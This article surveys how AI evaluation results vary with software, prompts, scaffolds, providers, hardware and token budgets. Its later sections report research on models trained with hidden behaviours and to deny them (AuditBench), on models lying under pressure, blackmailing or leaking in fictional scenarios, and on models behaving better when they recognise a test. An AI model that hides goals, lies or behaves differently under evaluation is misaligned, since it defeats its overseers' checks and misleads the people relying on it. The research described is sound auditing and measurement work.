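METR's move to Inspect is a rare chance to see whether changing the software changes the results. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model would complete half the time. To calculate it, METR runs the model on tasks with a wide range of human completion times, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

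In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which both replaced Vivaria with Inspect and revised the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and left about 102 as they were, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured how long real people took on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

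These are the horizons, in minutes, for the re-measured models that METR lists with both values.

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

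In the new version, older models have shorter horizons and newer models have longer ones, so progress looks faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days in the old version.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to Inspect. It could investigate this because it had run some models on the same tasks in both systems. The table shows its two comparisons, in minutes.

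| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Moving to Inspect made almost no difference to the horizon on the new tasks, but changed it on the old tasks by between −35% (GPT-4o) and +34% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), with no consistent direction.

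o3's horizon rose by 25 minutes overall, but the effects of the new software and the new tasks can't be fully separated, because the size of each depends on which is changed first. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it by 41. Changing the tasks first raises it by 22 minutes, and the new software then adds 3. Some of the difference between the two orders is probably chance, but the announcement doesn't estimate how much a horizon varies when nothing changes. METR's confidence intervals don't provide that estimate either, because they also cover variation from choosing different tasks. The new values mostly fall inside the old intervals, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that the old and new measurements agree.

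METR also compared the two systems task by task, which is a more sensitive test. For each model, it took the difference d in success rate on every task and asked whether the average difference was larger than chance would produce. With N tasks, the standard error of that average is

standard error = (standard deviation of d) / √N

This kind of comparison removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty, as Abbas and colleagues explain. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompt, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better. If so, the difference came from the scaffold, which is one of the parts that Inspect leaves to its users.

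METR's conclusion seems right for the models it ran in both systems, since the software can't explain why o3's horizon rose. The conclusion is less certain for GPT-5, which had the largest increase, because METR reports no run of it that changed only the software or only the tasks. METR apparently tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect can't have caused the 35% fall in its horizon.

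METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. A reader who sees a horizon for GPT-5 therefore needs to know which version it comes from, and also its date, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations in March 2026. METR published the data for both versions, so others can redo the analysis. But it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in the old version, partly because some were no longer available, and nobody can run those on the new tasks.

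## Do different groups running the same test get the same number?

METR could tell how much its change of software mattered because it ran the same models on the same tasks in both systems. When two organisations publish different scores for one model, usually no one has run such a comparison. The organisations' prompts, scaffolds, computers and budgets may all differ, so readers have to judge for themselves whether a gap of a few points means anything.

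### Four ways to ask 198 questions

GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark can be. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so an evaluator has little to decide except how to word the instructions and how much randomness to allow. Even so, Epoch AI found different choices in each of four popular libraries. (A *system message* is a standing instruction that the model receives before the question.)

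| Library | Tells the model to think step by step? | Required form of the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | None | 0.0 for models run through a company's interface |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | No | A letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

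Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. On a leaderboard, six points would look like a clear win, but for a score near 77% the usual formula gives

standard error = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points

If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more about one time in six, and the gap would have to exceed eight points to be significant at the 5% level. Also, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest scores from several settings. Four independent runs with a standard error of 3 points would span about six points on average, even if the settings made no difference. Epoch saw scores vary over a similar range when it repeated a single implementation.

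This doesn't prove that the prompt has no effect. It could be worth three or four points, and the calculation above would probably miss it. A sharper test compares the runs question by question, as METR did task by task, so that only the questions on which they disagree count. If the model gets b questions right only with the first setting and c questions right only with the second, then

difference = (b − c) / 198

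standard error ≈ √(b + c) / 198

A six-point gap is a net difference of 12 questions. If b is 16 and c is 4, the standard error is 2.3 points and the gap is significant. If b is 36 and c is 24, the standard error is 3.9 points and the gap is not significant. The two total scores are the same in both cases, so this test requires the results for each question.

### Developers' own scores

On GPQA-Diamond, at least, different organisations get about the same number. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models with its own test results.

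| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

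None of the gaps is statistically significant. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers published a higher score than Epoch's, but their average lead of 1.1 points is about one standard error, so the pooled results don't show inflation either. Epoch found no sign that companies had raised their scores by letting the model answer each question many times and taking the majority vote.

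The test is lenient because, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer could have inflated its score by three points and still passed. Epoch's standard errors also include the uncertainty from having only 198 questions, even though the developers used the same questions. But the result rules out large discrepancies, and the gaps are smaller than the largest ones Mai and Liang found when they reran MMLU.

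### Scaffolds and model providers

Agreement gets much worse when the model has to act as an agent. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent 500 real software problems and runs test code to check its repairs. Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 Thinking. If these are percentage points, the largest GPT-5 difference is 55 problems, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

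Readers can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because a scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Code cost less than CORE-Agent with both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised accuracy substantially with one model and lowered it with the other.

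Evaluators usually pay a provider to run the larger open models, and providers run the same model differently. When Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond and changed only the provider, every model's score varied. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty answers or cut them off before the advertised limit. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the benchmark properly, and several providers allow fewer. Amazon Bedrock never received the reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, the service that passed on Epoch's requests, so gpt-oss performed equally well at low, medium and high effort. Those scores could be misread as evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help.

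In this experiment, Epoch counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, which it doesn't do on its public leaderboard. The gaps are therefore probably wider than a careful evaluator would publish. But retrying failed requests would not catch every fault, because an answer that was cut short may arrive without an error message.

The interface used to send requests to a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. MiniMax has an interest in promoting its interface, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

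### The computer the agent works on

Evaluators can use the same model, scaffold and tasks and still get different scores if their computing setups differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic gave every container exactly that amount and shut it down the moment it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard used a more lenient system.

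Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, and gives these figures for three of them.

| Limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

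Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the agent could use methods that had previously been impossible. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools, so the two limits test different abilities, both of which are reasonable to test.

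This gap is too large to put down to chance (p < 0.01), unlike the six-point range on GPQA-Diamond. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this.

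Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This rule of thumb comes from one company's experiments, mostly with its own models. The three-point threshold seems sensible when only the hardware differs, but far too low when the scaffolds also differ.

### How much the agent may spend

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop an agent that hasn't finished. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far larger token budgets than usual. They used one scaffold, built in Inspect, for all five benchmarks in the table, and allowed unlimited submissions. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the table gives the largest.

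| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and the gain from additional tokens varied a great deal between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, additional tokens made almost no difference because the models had almost stopped improving within the usual token budget.

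The size of the gains on the two software benchmarks depends on the token budget at which the comparison starts. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. That is compatible with the small gains if most of the improvement comes before the top of the usual range. Published evaluations of TerminalBench stop anywhere between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, so two groups could both follow normal practice and get quite different scores.

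The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing. UK AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks much as METR does for its own tasks, but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best current models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. This is partly because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

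Two tests with the same budget can still give different scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts raised the first-answer score by 25.2 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

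### When governments ran the same tests

An international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a joint pilot in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that they chose widely used benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, to learn about the testing process rather than the model. The teams met weekly and, according to NIST, recorded their prompting strategies and settings such as temperature.

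The second exercise, in February 2025, compared models across languages and used human graders. Although the graders had detailed guides and had discussed the criteria thoroughly, Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that there was still room for interpretation, even within one language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, concludes from the first two exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

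The third exercise tested agents. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and each institute then varied different settings. The exercise therefore measured how sensitive the scores were to deliberate changes. This is easier to interpret than a comparison of three independent set-ups, but it is weaker evidence of how much the scores from such set-ups would have differed.

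Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that asking the models to reason in steps, which many evaluators would expect to help, lowered E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to 62.0% and F's from 56.5% to 55.6%. Adding a worked example lowered F's further, to 50.8%. Removing the Python tool changed success rates only modestly, because the agents ran Python from the command line instead. But on Intercode it multiplied token use by 13 for E and by 120 for F, which could easily have changed the scores under a tighter token limit.

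Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This is consistent with the later finding about large budgets. UK AISI says extra budget rarely changed results until recently because earlier models tended to lose track of long tasks and could not recover from mistakes.

The published accounts conflict on which model is sensitive to temperature. UK AISI's summary says that model F's accuracy fell as temperature rose, while model E's hardly changed. The full report says that E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. The two statements may refer to different analyses, or someone may have swapped the labels. Either way, readers can't tell from these accounts which model needs a low temperature.

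Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of E's failed Intercode runs and 40% of F's. The search can't show that a fault caused a failure, and a stronger agent might have found a way around many of the faults. In one task, the agent could not download a file that opened in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task called a file `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`, and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. The analysts found the wrong file name by reading transcripts. Comparing the institutes' scores would not have exposed it, because the institutes shared the fault.

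A separate part of the exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient than the people. Two groups could therefore publish different safety scores for the same transcripts if one used a model as the judge and the other used people.

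### One format for everyone's results

Evaluators who make different choices can still record them in the same way. Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a common file format with a public database of results, and it doesn't run tests itself. Each record describes one run and has up to five parts.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a log or a publication |
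| Model | Which model it was, and which provider or software ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples, stopping strings and so on |
| Results | Each score, with its scale, its uncertainty and whether higher is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompt, output and mark for every question, or an agent's full transcript |

Converters automatically turn the logs of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format. When the logs contain individual answers, the converters save them in a second file, which researchers can use to run the question-by-question test described above. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results.

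Two design decisions matter for comparing results. Contributors leave out unknown settings, so nobody mistakes a software default for a setting the evaluator reported. Each run also gets its own random identifier, so conflicting results for the same model and benchmark can all be kept. For example, LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores from 2023 are both valid records, and the information stored with them shows that they came from different harnesses.

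Occasionally a record contains enough to reconcile two numbers. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length. One widely used script counts the length in tokens, while lm-evaluation-harness counts it in words. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second, from exactly the same predictions. Anyone who knows both lengths can convert one into the other:

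perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens ÷ words)

The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, and 5.47 raised to the power 1.28 is roughly 8.79.

Most differences in set-up have no such formula. If two groups used different prompts, for example, someone has to run LLaMA 65B again to find out what it would have scored with the same one.

Even reruns can be hard to interpret. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. On one benchmark, the two sets of results had no questions in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows and the same recipe picked out different examples. On another, the official records for Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero, but in the rerun the model wrote answers and got a few right. On a test of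 factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' output.

Average scores would have hidden all of this. But an empty answer in a record doesn't show why the system returned nothing, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always find the cause of a discrepancy when details of how the model ran are missing.

### Blank fields

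Those details are usually missing. The database accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise exclude most existing results, and the provider or platform is absent or marked as unknown in 98% of its rows. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the database to build a public site that warns readers about such gaps. They checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a short list of settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. The maximum output length was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature in 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, which depend most on the set-up, neither the evaluation plan nor the limits on the run were described in any record.

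Developers reported fewer of their test settings than independent evaluators did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent records contained 16.6% of them. Some settings may be missing because the database's contributors copy many results from leaderboards and papers and may overlook settings published elsewhere. Even so, a reader who relies on the database still lacks those settings.

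Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, so there is usually no second score to compare. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94, or 52%. Those 94 cases are worth investigating, but the 52% is a poor estimate of how often evaluators really disagree. The 5% threshold takes no account of the size of the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, two independent runs of a model that scores 77% would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time through chance alone. The organisations also tend to overlap on popular models and benchmarks, so the 52% may not hold for the rest.

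To investigate a discrepancy between two groups' results, a third group would first need to know how the two set-ups differed, which it could learn from a complete record. It would then have to change one setting at a time and measure the effect, as Regnault did with his two kinds of glass.

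## What do the shared resources leave out?

Better records and careful reruns could explain many of the gaps between published scores, but they can't help with a model whose parameters are secret or a property that nobody knows how to score. The shared resources are mostly small or mid-sized open models and tests of skill, while researchers worry most about deception and hidden aims in frontier systems, the most capable at any given time.

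### From open models to closed ones

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope 2 covers models of up to 27 billion. Companies often keep the parameters of their best models private, so outside researchers can't read those models' activations or search them for circuits. They study open models instead and hope the findings carry over. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, it "remains uncertain" whether techniques developed on smaller models work on frontier systems.

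Several groups have tested an easier version of the question, whether findings transfer between open models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tests whether a larger model's circuit can be predicted from a smaller model's, without searching the larger one. This partly worked across two model families and six tasks. It worked best from the 1B to the 3B version of Llama 3, and less well over bigger gaps in size and in the Qwen 2.5 family. Sometimes the predicted circuit was more faithful than one found by searching the larger model directly. But the threefold increase from 1B to 3B is much smaller than the gap between a 3B model and a frontier system.

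Differences in architecture may matter more than differences in size. GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, in which each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares six models on three types of circuit and finds that attention type predicts a circuit's shape better than parameter count does. In the grouped-query models, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and disabling those heads broke the behaviour cleanly. In multi-head models of similar size, circuits were more spread out and harder to disable.

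*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also reports a difference between the two types, but it seems to be in the opposite direction. Intervening on the single most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in multi-head models but only 20% in grouped-query models. If grouped-query circuits depend on one or two heads, their figure should be higher. Differences in the tasks might explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, findings about individual heads in GPT-2 small are weak evidence about models with grouped-query attention.

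The same paper predicts that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should transfer between architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. It bases this on CKA, a measure of how similar different models' internal representations are, which runs from 0 to 1. The similarity is 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer stabilises and 0.274 in the layers after. Poor transfer in the late layers would be unfortunate for alignment, since the paper considers them the most relevant to behaviour. Even similar representations don't prove that findings will transfer, because some of the features the models shared had no causal role.

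*Position* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that findings from small models reliably generalise because representations grow more alike as models get larger and capabilities improve smoothly with size. It therefore calls for a rule requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. The evidence above only partly supports this optimism, but the proposal doesn't depend on it being entirely right. An analog with the same architecture and similar training data would remove some of the differences that make Pythia a doubtful stand-in, and the developer could check which findings also hold in the full-sized model.

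Researchers can also take a finding about a closed model and try to replicate it in open ones. Earlier work on Claude identified 171 directions in its activations that correspond to emotion concepts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a search for the same structure in two small open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In both, the main axis of variation among the emotion directions correlated with how pleasant the emotions are, at up to 0.76 and 0.83. Commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues on another Anthropic report about Claude include an outside replication of some of its findings on an open-weight model. Such replications show that a finding is not unique to Claude, but outsiders still have to trust the original result.

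No published study seems to have tested a circuit from an open model inside a closed frontier system, and only a developer could do so. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field also lacks an agreed account of what such a test should look for. A claim about a particular head can't be literally true of a model with a different number of layers, so researchers have to say what would count as the same mechanism in another model. One possible criterion is when the mechanism develops in training, and the paper finds that developmental milestones are highly correlated across models, with small differences in timing.

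### Models with planted behaviours

A shared model may also lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Pythia, for example, has no secret loyalty to discover. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the ground truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, so even when a model does misbehave, auditors may have no way to check their findings. Researchers therefore train known faults into open models and call the results *model organisms*.

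Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. They trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, with a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

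To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%. (Ten guesses leave room for luck, since an agent might list a common fault such as flattery without any evidence. Running it on an unmodified Llama would show how often this happens.)

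Tools that read or change activations, including SAEs, had mixed effects. The table shows the average percentage-point change in success rate across five such tools, compared with chat alone.

| The model learned the behaviour from | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

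A benchmark with only models like those in the top left cell would have suggested that interpretability tools help auditors. SAEs gave little benefit on average, but in one case they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. They surfaced latents related to AI regulation, which the agent investigated until it found that the model was biased against such regulation.

It isn't clear how closely these faults resemble ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that theirs may be easier to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. They cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 model organisms built from seven base models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an earlier finding that interpretability results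 from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking whether an organism's activations and written reasoning look natural before using it.

Some model organisms are closer to naturally occurring faults because nobody trains the fault in directly. In one example from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the training data contains only conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The model is then tested on whether it also confirms wrong answers. Real training could easily produce sycophancy by accident in a similar way.

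Planted behaviours are more useful for exposing weak auditing methods than for confirming good ones. On the hardest type of model in AuditBench, which learned its behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. A method that misses most planted faults gives little reassurance that it would find unknown ones. Even if it finds the planted faults, it may depend on traces that a natural fault wouldn't leave.

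### Safety scores that follow capability

The tests that research groups most often share cover knowledge, reasoning and programming. Harnesses can also run safety tests, and the official version of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, runs in Inspect. But some tests presented as safety benchmarks may also measure knowledge, reasoning and programming ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this by checking whether safety scores rise with general capability.

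They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and put each benchmark on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differed most. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

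Here each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
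| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

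For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first three tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by safetywashing.

How a benchmark scores a property can matter as much as which property it measures. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which HELM also covers, in two standard ways on the same MMLU questions. One measure had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy and the other had a 95.5% correlation.

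A property can matter even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since a model that avoids common misconceptions is better than one that repeats them. But when the correlation is high, the score can't show whether a safety technique achieved anything that extra capability would not have. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero, and the repeated Pythia runs suggest that gender-bias scores contain a lot of noise. The sycophancy result also deserves more attention than the label "low correlation" suggests, because capability predicted those scores quite well, with more capable models tending to score worse.

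Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not. Later results mostly fit this. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (whether a model reports what it believes) from accuracy (whether its beliefs are true). Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability.

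In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust correlations from small sets of models. Using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability, they found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such acts was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

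They also found a scoring rule that a useless policy can exploit. R-Judge asks a model whether recorded agent runs are safe, and scores it by F1. For precision P (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of unsafe runs that the model catches),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the runs are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some extent.

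### When a model recognises the test

A score on a behavioural test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of the test prompts as a test, misbehaves at rate t when it does, and misbehaves at rate u when it doesn't. The tester then sees

measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u

If a model recognises 90% of an evaluation's prompts as tests, behaves perfectly on those and misbehaves on 10% of the rest, its measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. In ordinary use, where there are no tests, its rate is 10%. A model that never recognises a test and misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere would also score 1% on the evaluation.

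An audit can easily miss behaviour that depends on the situation if the auditor never recreates that situation. One AuditBench model, for example, was trained to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An auditing agent with ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and tools that read or change activations didn't help. The agent did much better with a tool that had the target write the user's side of a conversation. The target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and from this clue the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Because this behaviour was deliberately trained and its trigger is the user's employer, not a test, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models behave differently when tested. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a model organism from Hua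 and colleagues (2025) that recognises when it is being evaluated, which would allow a more direct experiment.

Recognizing that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse. In the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. A model that treats the scenario as a story might blackmail someone because that fits the plot, while another might refuse only because it expects to be graded. The scores don't show how much of the gap between these models would remain if both believed the situation was real. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use and checking whether small changes to the obvious clues alter the result.

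### One scale for many capability tests

Capability researchers have come closer to a common unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe a way to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch publishes an ongoing version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

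expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark can't distinguish between models far below that level, which all score close to zero, or between models far above it, which all score close to 100%.

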